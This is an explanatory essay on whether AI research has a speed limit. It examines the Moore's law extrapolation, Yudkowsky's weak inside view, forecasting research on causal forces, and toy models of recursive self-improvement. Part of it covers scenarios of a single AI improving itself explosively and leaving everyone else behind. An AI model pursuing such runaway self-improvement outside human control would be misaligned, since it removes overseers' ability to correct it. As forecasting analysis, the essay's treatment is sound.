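# Is there a fundamental speed limit on AI research? The Moore's law argument, the weak inside view and their critics

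## The question, and the ideas needed to follow it

The debate over a speed limit on AI research is about how fast AI would improve once AI systems do the research that improves it. Suppose a laboratory staffed by people needs a year to build a markedly better system, then hands the work to AI researchers that are just as capable and think ten times as fast. The next improvement might take about five weeks. It might also take most of another year, because the remaining ideas are harder to find or because the fast researchers spend nearly all their time waiting for experiments to finish. People began arguing about which answer is closer to the truth long before any AI system could do such research, and much of the argument is about how to interpret the history of the computer chip.

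### The intelligence explosion

The idea that the process might run away goes back to the British mathematician Irving John Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine than people can. Good concluded that "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'" (quoted in History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity*).

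An intelligence explosion is a self-sustaining acceleration in which AI improves AI, each round making the next faster. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, explains "self-sustaining" with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started up in Chicago in December 1942. Whether its reaction could sustain itself depended on k, the average number of new neutrons that one neutron produces by splitting uranium atoms. If k is below one, any burst of neutrons dies away, but if k is above one, the count climbs without further help. Fermi's reactor ran at a k of only 1.0006, and its neutron level doubled every two minutes until he shut it down.

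For AI, the counterpart of k is the amount of further improvement that a given improvement produces. Yudkowsky sketches three outcomes. If the return is well below one, AI gets somewhat better and stalls, which he calls a fizzle. If it is slightly above one, growth speeds up gradually as machines take over more of the world's thinking, and people have some chance to react. If it is far above one, and the gains come quickly enough to reinvest, the result is Good's intelligence explosion. Yudkowsky uses the reactor to illustrate the idea, not to argue by analogy, since uranium atoms are not intelligent. The central question, as the philosopher David Chalmers puts it in a passage Yudkowsky quotes, is whether an increase of a certain size in a system's intelligence yields an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design.

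A speed-up differs from an explosion. If the laboratory's researchers become ten times faster only once, progress may settle at a higher rate. Yudkowsky also distinguishes Good's thesis from a general acceleration of the economy. His example of the latter is a 1998 model by the economist Robin Hanson, in which software copies of human brains do skilled work and the world economy doubles within months, although nobody is smarter than a human.

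### Moore's law

In the year of Good's paper, *Electronics* magazine asked Gordon Moore, who had co-founded Fairchild Semiconductor and would later co-found Intel, to predict the next ten years of the semiconductor industry. Moore "plotted a curve" from his few data points and extended it ten years, as he recalled in a passage that *Moore on Moore* reprints. On that curve, the number of components on a chip doubled every year. In 1975 he revised the forecast to a doubling every two years, or about 41% a year, which is how Moore's law is usually stated today.

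Ten yearly doublings multiply a number by about a thousand. By 1975 Intel was preparing memory chips with about 32,000 components, which IEEE Spectrum's *The Multiple Lives of Moore's Law* puts within a factor of two of the prediction. The same article notes that Moore counted resistors, capacitors and diodes as well as transistors, and that his interest was economic. His curve tracked the number of components per chip that made the cost of each component lowest.

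Later users of the phrase have been less careful. The Electrochemical Society quotes Moore complaining mildly that it had come to cover almost anything in the industry that looks like a straight line on semi-log paper, where steady percentage growth comes out straight. Arguments about AI mostly use the phrase in this loose way, to mean the growth of computing power. The trends it covers can diverge, so anyone who appeals to the steadiness of Moore's law has to say which one they mean. According to Yudkowsky, the trend in the speed of a single processor broke down in 2004, while the number of transistors in a given area stayed on track. *Moore's Law, past and future* adds that growth in raw computing power has slowed substantially over two decades, mainly because of heat, and that better software and specialised chips have made up part of the loss.

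The encyclopedia article *Moore's law* describes the law as an empirical relationship, not a law of physics, and notes that chip makers used the forecast to set their research targets. This helped make the forecast come true, so some of the smoothness of the curve may come from planning.

### Inside and outside views

Someone can estimate when they will finish their Christmas shopping by thinking through the trips, the shops and the list of presents, or by recalling when they finished last year. The second method is usually more accurate.

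The planning method is an inside view, a forecast built from the details and causes of the case at hand. Recalling last year's date is an outside view, a forecast based on how similar past cases (the reference class) turned out, ignoring what is special about this one. The terms come from the psychology of judgement, and the usual citation is Kahneman and Lovallo's *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993). They argued that decision makers tend to treat each problem as unique and neglect the statistics of the past, so their forecasts are too optimistic.

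The shopping example comes from an experiment by the psychologist Roger Buehler and his colleagues, which Yudkowsky describes in *Planning Fallacy*, on the site Read the Sequences. One group described exactly where, when and how they would shop, and on average they expected to finish more than a week before Christmas. A second group gave only a date, which averaged four days before Christmas. Both groups finished about three days before Christmas, so the extra detail had made the forecast worse.

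That experiment compared a detailed plan with a casual guess and did not test anyone's memory of the previous year. Another study from the same group comes closer to doing so. Japanese students expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline, although when asked about earlier essays, they remembered finishing only one day before. They finished the new essays one day before the deadline too. *Knowledge of Previous Tasks* gives the standard explanation, which is that people focus on the task in front of them and ignore what they know about similar past tasks. Buehler's summary for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology (SPSP) reports the same bias in household chores and subway construction.

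Kahneman met this problem himself in 1976, when he was on a team writing a school curriculum on judgement and decision making. According to the extract in *Kahneman's Planning Anecdote*, he asked everyone present to write down how many months a complete draft would take. A colleague then compared the team with others that had attempted something similar, which gave a grim forecast. Kahneman later admitted in McKinsey Quarterly that this outside forecast had been accurate by a fluke. He argued for the outside view on general grounds, saying that it gives the right ballpark "if the reference class is properly chosen".

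For shopping the condition is easy to meet, since one December is much like another. It is far from clear what to compare with AI systems doing AI research. Earlier decades of chip making, earlier jumps in world economic growth and earlier prophecies of a transformed world would lead to very different forecasts. So a person can accept all the psychologists' findings and still doubt that they settle this case. Yudkowsky accepts the findings for ordinary projects, and his essay tells planners to ask how long similar projects took and to believe the answer, however long it sounds. For AI he prefers what he calls the weak inside view, which reasons about causes and draws only loose conclusions, and only where the support strongly favors one side.

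### The 2008 debate

Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky had the best-known exchange on these matters in late 2008, on the blog *Overcoming Bias*. Hanson recalls in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* that they were co-bloggers at the time. The posts later became a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), which introduces Hanson as an associate professor of economics at George Mason University and Yudkowsky as a research fellow at the book's publisher, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Hanson had also trained in physics and philosophy and spent nine years as a computer researcher. They debated again, this time in person, at the trading firm Jane Street Capital in June 2011, according to LessWrong's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*.

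According to Hanson's summary, he and Yudkowsky both thought that machine intelligence would more likely than not arrive within a century and that its impact would be almost without precedent. Their largest disagreement was over the chance that a single AI, written by programmers rather than copied from a human brain, would go suddenly and without warning from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put the chance below 1% and wrote that Yudkowsky "seems to put it as over 10%".

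"Suddenly" was meant literally. Yudkowsky defines a fast increase as one that takes weeks or hours rather than years or decades, in a passage quoted in the later review *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*. Hanson's view has not changed much since. In *What Are Reasonable AI Fears* (2023), he gave a similar scenario a probability of "much less than one percent", although that version also has the AI's goals changing radically as it grows, which makes it less likely.

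These odds are not odds on a speed limit. Hanson expects machine intelligence to speed up the economy enormously, based on the few past occasions when growth shifted to a faster rate, but he doubts that one project would race ahead of everybody else. Someone could share that doubt and still think AI research will go much faster once AI does it.

### Three meanings of "speed limit"

People who say that AI research has a speed limit may mean any of three things, and evidence for one is often not evidence for the others.

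In the strict sense, a speed limit is a cap on how fast research can advance, however fast or numerous the researchers are. A field already at its cap would gain nothing from better minds. This is a strong claim, and steady progress is not enough to establish it. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, once suggested to Yudkowsky, off the cuff, that chips might become harder to improve at the same rate as machine minds got better at improving them. Progress would then continue at its old pace and look capped, even though still better minds would speed it up.

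A bottleneck is an input to research that stays slow while thinking speeds up. Suppose a project takes twenty days, ten spent thinking and ten waiting for an experiment. Researchers who think ten times as fast finish it in eleven days, and researchers who think a million times as fast need ten days and about one second. As long as the experiment takes ten days, faster thinking cannot quite double the pace. Unlike a cap, though, a bottleneck can shift, because the researchers might find a quicker experiment, run several at once, or learn to do without some of them. Yudkowsky allows for such delays when he discusses minds a million times faster than ours, since he restricts the figure to thinking that does not require "waiting on the external world".

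The physical ceiling is the limit on how good computers can ultimately get. Physics sets a minimum energy for each irreversible operation on one bit, equal to kT ln 2, where T is the absolute temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant (not the reactor's k). At room temperature, 20 watts, roughly the power a human brain uses, would allow at most about 7 × 10²¹ such operations a second. Yudkowsky assumes the brain has about 10¹⁴ synapses, the connections between its cells, each active around once a second. On those rough numbers, 20 watts allows some 70 million operations for every synaptic event, or about 70 if the whole brain ran a million times faster on the same power.

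So there is a limit, and it appears to be far above where we are now. We can't infer from its height how long research will take to reach it, which could be centuries or a short time. Yudkowsky described both a limit and a sharp acceleration when he wrote in 2008 that computation "might spike to the limits of physics and then stop forever".

Both sides of the dispute use Moore's law. Some people take its steadiness as a sign of a limit, because the doublings continued through many generations of hardware, as if something other than the engineers' effort or talent set the pace. Kurzweil's charts reflect the same way of thinking, though he was not arguing for a speed limit. They extend the historical trend past the point where a thousand dollars buys a billion times the computing power of a human brain, and the pace does not change when minds that powerful become available to design the chips.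 Yudkowsky points out that people produced every one of those doublings with neurons that ran at the same speed throughout, so the record contains no case in which the designers themselves became faster.

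## How the weak inside view works as a forecasting method

If chip designers never became faster during the industry's history, a chart of that history cannot show what would happen if they did, so the forecast needs another source. Yudkowsky proposed one in *The Weak Inside View*, a blog post of 18 November 2008 that grew out of a conversation with Hanson at a conference in Oxford. Hanson had suggested checking whether Yudkowsky's theory could reproduce growth rates already observed. This surprised Yudkowsky, who had never thought that his theory ought to produce numbers.

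He used to extend Moore's law to predict when computers would match the brain's hardware. He stopped when he realised that the amount of hardware a mind needs depends on how well the mind is designed, and after that he made only qualitative predictions. The post gives his reasons, though he admits that he worked some of them out after he had formed the habit.

### Three kinds of problem

The post, now a chapter of the book by Hanson and Yudkowsky, sorts forecasting problems by what the forecaster knows about the causes and how many similar cases exist.

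Sometimes people can predict each part of a system precisely even though nobody has seen the whole system before. Engineers plotted the path of the first moon rocket before anyone launched it, and chip designers verify a processor's design before a factory makes it. Yudkowsky calls this the strong inside view, and he accepts its precise predictions.

For writing a textbook, however, he recommends the outside view. No author can calculate the delays in advance, but many people have written textbooks, and similar problems delayed them.

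He recommends the weak inside view for the remaining problems, where the underlying causes have changed so much that old cases are a poor guide and nobody understands the parts well enough to calculate the outcome.

An earlier post, *The Outside View's Domain* (June 2008), argues for the third category in a mock-Platonic dialogue. Plato's *Phaedo* contains an argument that life must come from death, since waking comes from sleep. Yudkowsky invents a sceptic, Phaecrinon, who answers that dying and falling asleep have different inner workings, and that a life could just as well resemble a candle, which burns down and does not relight the next day. Phaecrinon takes disagreement over what a new thing resembles as a sign that the outside view no longer applies.

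Yudkowsky's Plato objects that any software manager can say his project is as unlike other projects as a cat is unlike a human, and so ignore the statistics. Phaecrinon answers only that such managers are fools and nothing can be done about them. This is a real weakness in the scheme, because the experiments on shopping and essays showed that people are bad at noticing when their own case is ordinary, and the scheme relies on them to decide whether their case is new.

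### Surface and deep

Hanson kept asking what Yudkowsky meant by "deep" and "surface" reasoning. Yudkowsky answers in the post with a test, which is to be suspicious when somebody carries a "level N feature" across "a shift in level N − 1 causes". For Moore's law, the upper level is the number of transistors on a chip each year, and the level below is the engineers who put them there and how fast those engineers think.

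Extending the curve from 2008 to 2015 passes the test. The engineers of 2015 would still be people with the same kind of brain, doing the same kind of work, so whatever had produced the curve would probably continue to produce it. Yudkowsky said he wouldn't bet against anyone who simply extended the graph that far. Extending it past the arrival of superintelligence fails the test, because the engineers would no longer be human. This second extrapolation is "surface" because it continues the same curve without describing the change in what causes it.

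Who the engineers are matters to the extent that the pace of chip making depends on the pace of human thought, which the next section examines. If Moore's law were a basic law of physics, their identity would not matter and the test would be unnecessary.

The test shows only when past data stop being good evidence. An extrapolation can pass it and still be wrong. Yudkowsky mentions house prices, which rose for a long time and then fell without any great change in how the housing market works. An extrapolation can also fail the test and turn out right, if some other cause happens to keep the trend going.

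The weak inside view also depends on a prior opinion about which causes matter. Hanson complained of this in the comments on Yudkowsky's post *Surface Analogies and Deep Causes*. Hanson had merely listed a historical pattern in one post, but in a later one he had tried to interpret it through deeper causes, and Yudkowsky still called it surface similarity. In 2010, in the comments on *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter*, Hanson suggested treating the distinction between inside and outside views as a matter of degree. He described outside views as using concepts that are close to what anyone can observe and already known to be useful, and inside views as using more internal concepts and longer chains of inference. This description makes the risk of deeper explanations clearer than Yudkowsky's does, because each added inference is another chance for error.

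### From causes to a direction

Yudkowsky sets two conditions for trusting the weak inside view over a surface extrapolation. The reasoning must reach a deeper causal level than the trend, and the balance of support must be "sufficiently lopsided". A forecaster who meets both may say "things should speed up here", but not that the doubling time should fall by half, or even that growth will still be exponential. Yudkowsky doubts that even a perfect understanding of intelligence would supply such numbers, since the time an AI needs to solve a problem may depend on features of the problem that nobody has explored yet.

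Armstrong and Collopy (1993) give a good worked example, an epidemic, in *Causal Forces*, a study of how to combine knowledge of causes with extrapolating trends. They point out that the forces acting on an epidemic change as it goes on. Early on, more cases mean more carriers, and later, immunisation slows the spread.

Suppose that cases of a disease have doubled every week for two months, and a health service now begins to vaccinate. Extending the curve for eight more weeks gives 256 times as many cases. A forecaster using the weak inside view first asks what produces the curve, which is infected people meeting people who can still catch the disease. Vaccination reduces the number who can still catch it, so the extended curve is a surface extrapolation that ignores a change in the cause. The forecaster then lists the factors that could slow or speed up the spread. Vaccination slows it,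 as does the growing number of people who have recovered. People may grow careless once a vaccine exists, or a more contagious strain may appear, and either would speed it up. If the vaccine is good and most people take it, the factors slowing the spread far outweigh the others, and the forecaster can say that growth should slow down, but not when cases will peak.

The forecaster could do better with a few measurements. If each case used to infect two people, and the vaccine fully protects half the population, each case will now infect about one, and the number of new cases will stop growing. This calculation is closer to the moon rocket example than to the weak inside view.

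But if only 2% of people take the vaccine while a new strain spreads twice as easily, growth will speed up, even though vaccination still slows the spread. When forces push in both directions, a forecaster needs a rough idea of their sizes to predict even the direction of change. So a judgement that support is lopsided is partly quantitative, because the forecaster is estimating that the forces on one side far outweigh those on the other, usually without writing any numbers down.

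### The Lucas critique

Five years later Yudkowsky found a parallel for his method in economics. The Phillips curve relates inflation to unemployment, and in the data economists had collected, one tended to be low when the other was high. A central bank looking at the curve might conclude that it could lower unemployment by tolerating more inflation.

In 1976, when the United States had both high inflation and high unemployment, the economist Robert Lucas published an explanation of what had gone wrong. Economists had observed the Phillips curve, in which higher inflation accompanied lower unemployment, while the Federal Reserve was trying to keep inflation moderate. Employers and employees had formed their expectations under that policy. When the Fed stopped holding inflation down to push unemployment lower still, employers and employees began to expect continuing inflation and adjusted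 to it. The curve then shifted, because it had described how people behaved under the earlier policy.

Lucas drew a general lesson, now known as the Lucas critique. To predict the effect of a new policy, economists should model what stays the same when the policy changes, such as people's preferences, the available technology and the limits on resources, and then work out what people will do. They should not extend a relationship observed under the old policy.

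The analogy with Moore's law helps explain why Yudkowsky liked the Lucas critique. The Moore's law graph corresponds to the Phillips curve, and replacing human engineers with faster minds corresponds to the new policy. The deeper quantities would be how difficult each improvement in chips is and how fast thinking produces the knowledge needed to make it. Yudkowsky contrasts the critique with the outside view and thinks forecasters can learn from both. The outside view is a reason to use curves they can measure, and the critique is a reason to look for quantities that would still apply after the change.

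Lucas's argument shows only that an old curve may shift when the conditions behind it change, not in which direction. A forecaster who has rejected the extension of Moore's law still has to argue separately that progress would speed up.

Lucas also wanted quantitative models that economists could check against wages, prices and employment. Yudkowsky calls for a model of that kind for AI in the same paper, but he concedes that his own "only made vague qualitative predictions" because he lacked the data for more. He also concedes that complicated models are hard to fit to limited data, and that curves nobody can observe directly leave plenty of room for error. The difficulty of improving a chip is such a curve. Unlike the number of transistors, which anyone can count, difficulty and knowledge are quantities that the theorist has introduced.

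### Who decides that the support is lopsided

Yudkowsky offers no procedure for this, so the forecaster decides. Some cases are easy. Phaecrinon remarks that even an inside view of writing a textbook would show that the project is unlikely to destroy the Earth. For anything harder, he wants "extremely lopsided" support before drawing "even a tentative conclusion", and he says that just recognising such cases takes an effort of rationality.

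The comments on the 2008 post show how hard this is. Yudkowsky's example of lopsided support was the effect that much faster engineers would have on chip making. A commenter called Russell questioned whether the support was lopsided, and in which direction, because computers were already doing more and more of the work of designing chips and the doubling time had not shortened. Yudkowsky replied that he did not know how to resolve this disagreement "in any systematic way". Another commenter reasoned from causes, as Yudkowsky does, but picked a different cause. This commenter argued that chip makers improve their products because competitors force them to, so a dominant AI without rivals might run for a hundred years on the chips it started with. The commenter thought this unlikely, but the argument is still an inside view that supports the opposite conclusion.

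Yudkowsky's 2013 paper gives a better idea of what lopsided support might look like. Hanson had estimated future growth from his model of software copies of human brains. Yudkowsky answered that faster minds, larger minds and better-designed minds would each increase growth further. He could not measure by how much, but he thought that leaving them out must make the estimate too low. This argument is sound as long as the list of omissions is fair. If a critic adds factors that slow research down, the direction of the bias is no longer obvious. Hanson replied that every model leaves out important factors, and that leaving one out doesn't mean the modeler thinks it negligible.

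Forecasting research offers a more disciplined way to decide. Armstrong and Collopy took 126 yearly economic and demographic series from an earlier forecasting competition. Each independently judged whether the forces on a series pushed it up or down, reinforced or opposed its recent movement, or drew it back towards an average. One of them repeated the exercise about three months later. They counted the forces as clear only if the two agreed, the repeated judgements matched the originals, and neither reported being unsure.

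Even for familiar things like sales and populations, the two judges could not clearly classify the forces acting on 47 of the 126 series. They could not classify the forces on 22 of them at all, and the forces on the other 25 were unclear. The test was also lenient, because the judges were colleagues who had designed the categories together.

One can apply the same standard to AI, with Hanson and Yudkowsky as the two judges. The claim that machine intelligence should speed up growth would pass, but the claim that a single AI would suddenly leave everyone else behind would fail, even if one of them thinks the evidence overwhelmingly supports it.

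### What would count as a failed prediction

A forecast that progress will speed up would be wrong if much faster engineers arrived and chips then improved more slowly than they did under human engineers. Yudkowsky wrote that he would be "downright indignant" if that happened. But the forecast would be right whether progress sped up by 2% or a thousandfold, and those would be very different worlds. Someone who chose between faster and slower by tossing a coin would also be right half the time, so a single success would be little evidence that the method works.

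A commenter called Tim raised a separate problem, that predictions without dates are often impossible to refute. Someone who predicts that people will copy their minds into computers, but doesn't say when, can still claim in 2060 that it just hasn't happened yet, he argued. Yudkowsky agreed that this was a problem, but asked whether he should pretend to know when AI would begin to improve itself.

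A conditional prediction, such as "Progress will speed up if researchers think much faster", needs no date, because anyone can check it once such researchers exist. It has been confused with unconditional predictions such as "AI will begin to improve itself", which do need a date and to which Tim's objection fully applies.

A forecaster who can't give a precise date can still give probabilities. One commenter asked Yudkowsky to imagine spreading a million valuable tokens over the next hundred years, knowing that he would keep only those placed on the year when machine intelligence reached some milestone. The way he spread them would express his uncertainty without false precision. Yudkowsky had asked Hanson how surprised he would be if his long-run pattern of growth did not continue, and in his reply to the post Hanson put the chance of that at between a quarter and a half. Someone could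 score forecasts like these by checking, for example, whether a forecaster who repeatedly calls a direction 95% likely is wrong about one time in twenty.

One of Yudkowsky's own examples shows why a score would help. In *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter*, his example of a "weak, vague, qualitative" prediction is that some AI will eventually "go FOOM" (improve itself explosively) and will do so locally, without the rest of the economy speeding up alongside it. This prediction is vague about the date and the rate, but it confidently answers the question on which he and Hanson disagreed most, and it is much bolder than "things should speed up".

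### The track record

Yudkowsky himself asked how the two styles of forecasting had performed when they disagreed over a change in causes. He found it "kinda hard to think of what that historical case would be" and acknowledged that he might not know enough history.

The closest thing to systematic evidence is the work on causal forces, and some of it supports Yudkowsky. For the 79 series whose forces were clear, Armstrong and Collopy found that adding judgements about those forces to their forecasting rules cut the median error six years ahead from 14.3% to 12.3%. One year ahead, it made almost no difference. For the 25 series with unclear forces, the error six years ahead rose slightly, from 13.0% to 13.9%, which could be chance. They advise forecasters to leave causal judgements out when the forces are unclear. This advice is close to Yudkowsky's second condition, so the results give that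 condition some support.

They also tested 20 series in which causes and trend conflicted. For forecasts six years ahead, a standard method that extends the recent trend had a median error of 19.9%, compared with 11.9% for assuming no change from the last known value. Assuming no change also did much better over long periods in four other data sets. Armstrong and Collopy (2001), in *Identification of Asymmetric Prediction Intervals through Causal Forces*, later examined 671 forecasts for series with such a conflict and found that 81% of the errors were in the direction the causes pointed.

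Related methods also help under good conditions and make little difference otherwise. *Decomposition by Causal Forces* (Armstrong, 2005) reports that splitting a series into parts with different causes cut the error by more than half in nine series that fully or partly met the paper's conditions, and changed little in three that did not. *Rule Based Forecasting* (2020) describes a fuller system of such rules, which beat a plain average of several methods by a third under ideal conditions and did no better or worse otherwise.

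These results deserve limited weight. By the counts in the 1993 study, at most about nine of the 20 conflicting series came from the group with clear forces, so very few cases met both of Yudkowsky's conditions. More importantly, his claim about Moore's law involves no such conflict, because the trend and the force both point up. Under Armstrong and Collopy's rules, a forecaster would extend such a trend without adjustment, as Kurzweil did. Their judges said only whether a quantity would rise or fall, not whether its growth would accelerate.

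Individual historical cases are harder to judge. Phaecrinon mentions the Wright brothers' aeroplane, which flew although every earlier flying machine had failed. Someone taking the outside view would have predicted that it would fail. But the builders of the failed machines also had ideas about causes, and the Wrights succeeded through careful measurement, so the case is closer to the strong inside view.

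The breakdown of the Phillips curve is a better example. Lucas wrote after it had begun, but Milton Friedman and Edmund Phelps had argued in the late 1960s that the trade-off between inflation and unemployment would not last once people came to expect inflation. They used a deeper cause to predict the direction of change, contrary to a well-known curve, and they turned out to be right.

On the other side, Russell named two failures: Xanadu, Ted Nelson's hypertext project, and Star Bridge, a company that built what it called hypercomputers. Russell held that both had planned around a theory of why computing would advance faster or slower than Moore's law, and had "come to grief", while people who just looked at the graphs had succeeded. He gave no details, and an ambitious technology project can fail for many reasons. Neither faced a change in who designs the chips, so by Yudkowsky's own scheme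 they should have used the graph. The two cases do suggest that people are easily convinced by their own causal stories when they shouldn't be.

A hypothetical failure in Yudkowsky's dialogue is more troubling because the reasoning sounds sensible. Plato asks Phaecrinon to suppose that nobody has ever written a textbook. Someone who knew only about Christmas shopping might reason that a shopper can't control crowds and traffic, whereas an author controls all the work, so the textbook should be finished comfortably before its deadline. The argument is based on causes and appears to have lopsided support, yet textbooks tend to be finished late.

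The most instructive real case is probably the break in the single-processor trend in 2004, when clock speeds stopped rising. *Model Combination and Adjustment*, a 2013 LessWrong post, presents predicting this as a case where an informed inside view works best. A reader asked whether anyone had predicted it, and a researcher working for the post's author investigated.

The causes were already known. For decades engineers had made transistors smaller and lowered the voltage at the same time, which let them raise the speed without overheating the chip. But a transistor leaks current even when it is off, and each tenth of a volt cut from the threshold at which it switches on increases the leakage about tenfold. The voltage eventually had to stop falling, and from then on higher speeds would mean more heat. Robert Dennard and his colleagues had pointed out the leakage problem in 1974, and in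 a 1995 paper he and his co-authors expected it to remain manageable until 2004. In 1999 the industry's planners warned of a "Red Brick Wall" by 2005, and two years later they changed the date to 2003.

Yet the same planners kept publishing speed projections that proved far too high, and corrected them only in 2007, when they cut expected long-term growth from about 17% a year to about 8%. They described the figures as targets, so it is hard to know what they really expected. The researcher found many warnings that the trend might break, but nobody who had said that it would. Of two software developers who had lived through the period, one remembered the limit as obvious and the other remembered no such expectation among programmers.

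So the industry had identified the right cause thirty years early and, near the end, roughly the right date. But it could not tell whether the support was lopsided. Engineers had found ways around earlier obstacles and might have done so again. Dennard told the researcher that betting against Moore's law "was often a losing game".

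## The Moore's law argument, step by step

Nobody has to bet against Moore's law to accept the argument that Yudkowsky built on it. He takes it for granted that the doublings would have gone on for a while under human engineers, and asks what would happen to their pace if the engineers thought faster. His reasoning comes down to three premises and a conclusion:

1. Engineers' thinking is one of the main causes of Moore's law.
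2. All the data on Moore's law come from engineers whose brains ran at one speed.
3. Faster minds do more thinking in a calendar year.
4. Therefore, if faster minds took over the engineering, chips would improve more per calendar year than Moore's law predicts.

### The premises

For the first premise, Yudkowsky argues in his 2013 paper that each generation of chips takes more knowledge and better manufacturing than the last, and that people supply both by inventing tools, testing physical theories and writing design software. He thinks a doubling takes eighteen months (the figure he uses) because people need that long to do the work. The 2008 post, reprinted in the book by Hanson and Yudkowsky, calls human thought "a primary causal force", which leaves room for other causes, such as money and factories. The more these other causes contribute, the less faster thinking would speed up progress.

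The second premise explains why the historical record can't settle the question. In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, another post from late 2008, Yudkowsky compares two hypotheses. Computing power might grow exponentially with calendar time or with subjective time, meaning the amount of thinking, experimenting and building researchers have done. As long as researchers run at a constant speed, every calendar year contains one subjective year, and both hypotheses fit the data equally well. Yudkowsky prefers the second because of what we know about causes. That is a fair reason, but decades of data give his hypothesis no advantage over its rival, so the argument depends almost entirely on the first premise.

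Yudkowsky also had to account for chip engineers' use of computers. He attributed to a commenter, Tim Tyler, the view that Moore's law already involves feedback, since each generation of chips helps people design the next. Tyler objected that the quoted words weren't his, but was willing to defend the position. If he is right, the historical Moore's law curve already includes some of the speed-up that Yudkowsky expects later.

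Yudkowsky answered with a thought experiment in which Intel's engineers in 2008 had to work with computers from 1998, or received sealed machines from 2018. He guessed that the doubling time would change from eighteen months to about nineteen with the older computers or seventeen with the newer ones. But if the engineers were themselves software running on the chips, moving them to chips from six doublings ahead would make everything they do 64 times as fast in calendar time. One commenter objected that nobody could simulate a modern chip design on 1998 hardware. Yudkowsky replied that Intel would pay to link many old machines together, though he allowed that simulating the physics of new chip technologies might be a real problem. He did not work at Intel and said that he was guessing, but the distinction between using a faster computer and running on one holds even if his guess was off by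 several months.

The third premise is close to a definition, but it matters that the minds are faster and not just more numerous. Some discoveries can only come after others. Nobody could have invented the jet plane at the same time as the internal combustion engine. Adding researchers does little to speed up such a sequence, whereas faster minds finish every step sooner. Yudkowsky's evidence is that Intel, which spent about 17% of its sales on research, could with some difficulty have hired twice as many researchers, but did not double its staff to get new chips twice as fast. Carl Shulman, who commented on a draft of the paper, suggested that Intel might instead be waiting to build on discoveries from outside the company.

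### Infinity in 36 months

Yudkowsky turns the argument into numbers by what he calls a "fully-as-naive extrapolation in the other direction". Human researchers take eighteen months to double the speed of computers. Suppose that the researchers are now programs, that they start at human speed, and that they move onto the new chips as soon as these are ready. They then think twice as fast, so the next eighteen months of work take nine calendar months. The doubling after that takes four and a half. The total is

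18 + 9 + 4.5 + 2.25 + … = 18 × (1 + ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + …) = 36 months,

and because the series has infinitely many terms, the speed at the end of those 36 months is infinite. Almost everything happens at the end. Human engineers would need fifteen years for ten doublings, and the programs would complete their tenth about a day before the three years are up.

The paper also gives a version in which progress is continuous. Write t for calendar time, τ for the subjective time that the researchers have lived through, T for the eighteen months, and s for their speed compared with a human's. Moore's law, counted in subjective time, is

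s = 2^(τ/T).

Researchers running at speed s live through s months of subjective time in each calendar month, so

dτ/dt = s.

Differentiating the first equation and substituting the second gives

ds/dt = (ln 2/T) × s × dτ/dt = (ln 2/T) × s².

With s = 1 at the start, the solution is

s = 1/(1 − t ln 2/T).

The denominator shrinks to zero when t reaches T/ln 2, which is about 26 months. By month 24 the researchers think 13 times as fast as at the start, while ordinary Moore's law would have made chips about two and a half times as fast. (Yudkowsky leaves out the constants and writes the equation as y′ = e^y, with the solution y = −log(c − t).)

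The two answers differ because of when the researchers get their upgrades. In the series, they think at the old speed until a whole doubling is finished. In the continuous version, they benefit from each small improvement as soon as they make it, so the first doubling takes 13 months instead of 18 and the second six and a half instead of nine. Each doubling, and therefore the total, takes 1/(2 ln 2), or about 0.72, times as long as in the series. Chip makers bring out new products in generations, so the series is closer to how their industry works. With a doubling time of two years, the usual figure for Moore's law, the series gives 48 months and the continuous version about 35.

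### What the calculation takes for granted

*Sustained Strong Recursion* lists most of the assumptions openly, and a few more follow from the equations:

- The researchers are software on the newest chips, and their thinking speeds up in proportion to the chips, even though chips have lately improved more by doing many things at once than by doing each thing faster.
- Moving to new chips takes no time.
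- Customers and investors live on the same chips, so demand and money keep pace with the research.
- Robotics advances along the same curve and gives the researchers hands and instruments as fast as their thoughts.
- Each doubling takes the same amount of subjective work as the one before, however many have gone before it.
- Physical limits are still far away.

Yudkowsky called the scenario "not the tiniest bit realistic" and, by his standards, not very interesting, because its researchers become faster but not smarter. Hanson complained in the comments that the model was "extremely stark" and left out items usually found in even the simplest standard models of economic growth.

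The assumption of equal work per doubling produces the infinity, but the method doesn't depend on it. Anyone who expects Moore's law to slow down can use a different curve. Yudkowsky imagines that chips would have stagnated for ten years from 2020 under human engineers. Programs doing the same research would need the same ten subjective years to get past the obstacle. If they were already running 64 times as fast as people, an outside observer would see a pause of about eight weeks. The fourth assumption is harder to relax, because a researcher waiting for a slow instrument gains nothing from thinking quickly. For that case, Yudkowsky suggests replacing the progress of chips in the equation with the progress of sensors and manipulators.

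### A year of thought in 31 seconds

In the 2013 paper, Yudkowsky considers the objection that this whole argument relies on "difficulty" and "knowledge", which nobody has ever measured, whereas anyone can count transistors. He answers it with an extreme case that needs no equations.

Neurons fire about 2 to 200 times a second, and signals travel along nerve fibres at 1 to 100 metres a second, less than a millionth of the speed of light. He concludes from these speeds, and from the heat the brain gives off per operation, that physics should permit minds a million times faster than ours without exotic hardware. Such a mind would do a year's thinking in 31 seconds. He asks whether these minds would still need eighteen months to produce the next generation of computers, when that would give them a million and a half years of thinking time.

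It is very hard to answer yes, because that would mean thinking takes up none of the time between one generation of chips and the next, which is false of all known engineering. So the experiment makes a strong case against assuming that the calendar version of Moore's law would hold whoever did the work.

The argument is much weaker evidence of how big the change would be. If twelve of the eighteen months went to building and testing that faster thinking can't speed up, even these minds would need a year for each generation. The answer to Yudkowsky's question would still be no, but the speed-up would be small enough that the industry might attribute it to an unusually productive year.

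The experiment differs from the 36-month calculation in two further ways. Its minds are fast from the outset and do not get faster by designing chips, so there is no feedback loop and their speed does not go to infinity. The experiment also assumes that somebody has already built these minds. The laws of physics allow them, but that does not tell us how to build them, and an argument about what they would do cannot show how soon, or whether, anybody will.

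### Earlier versions

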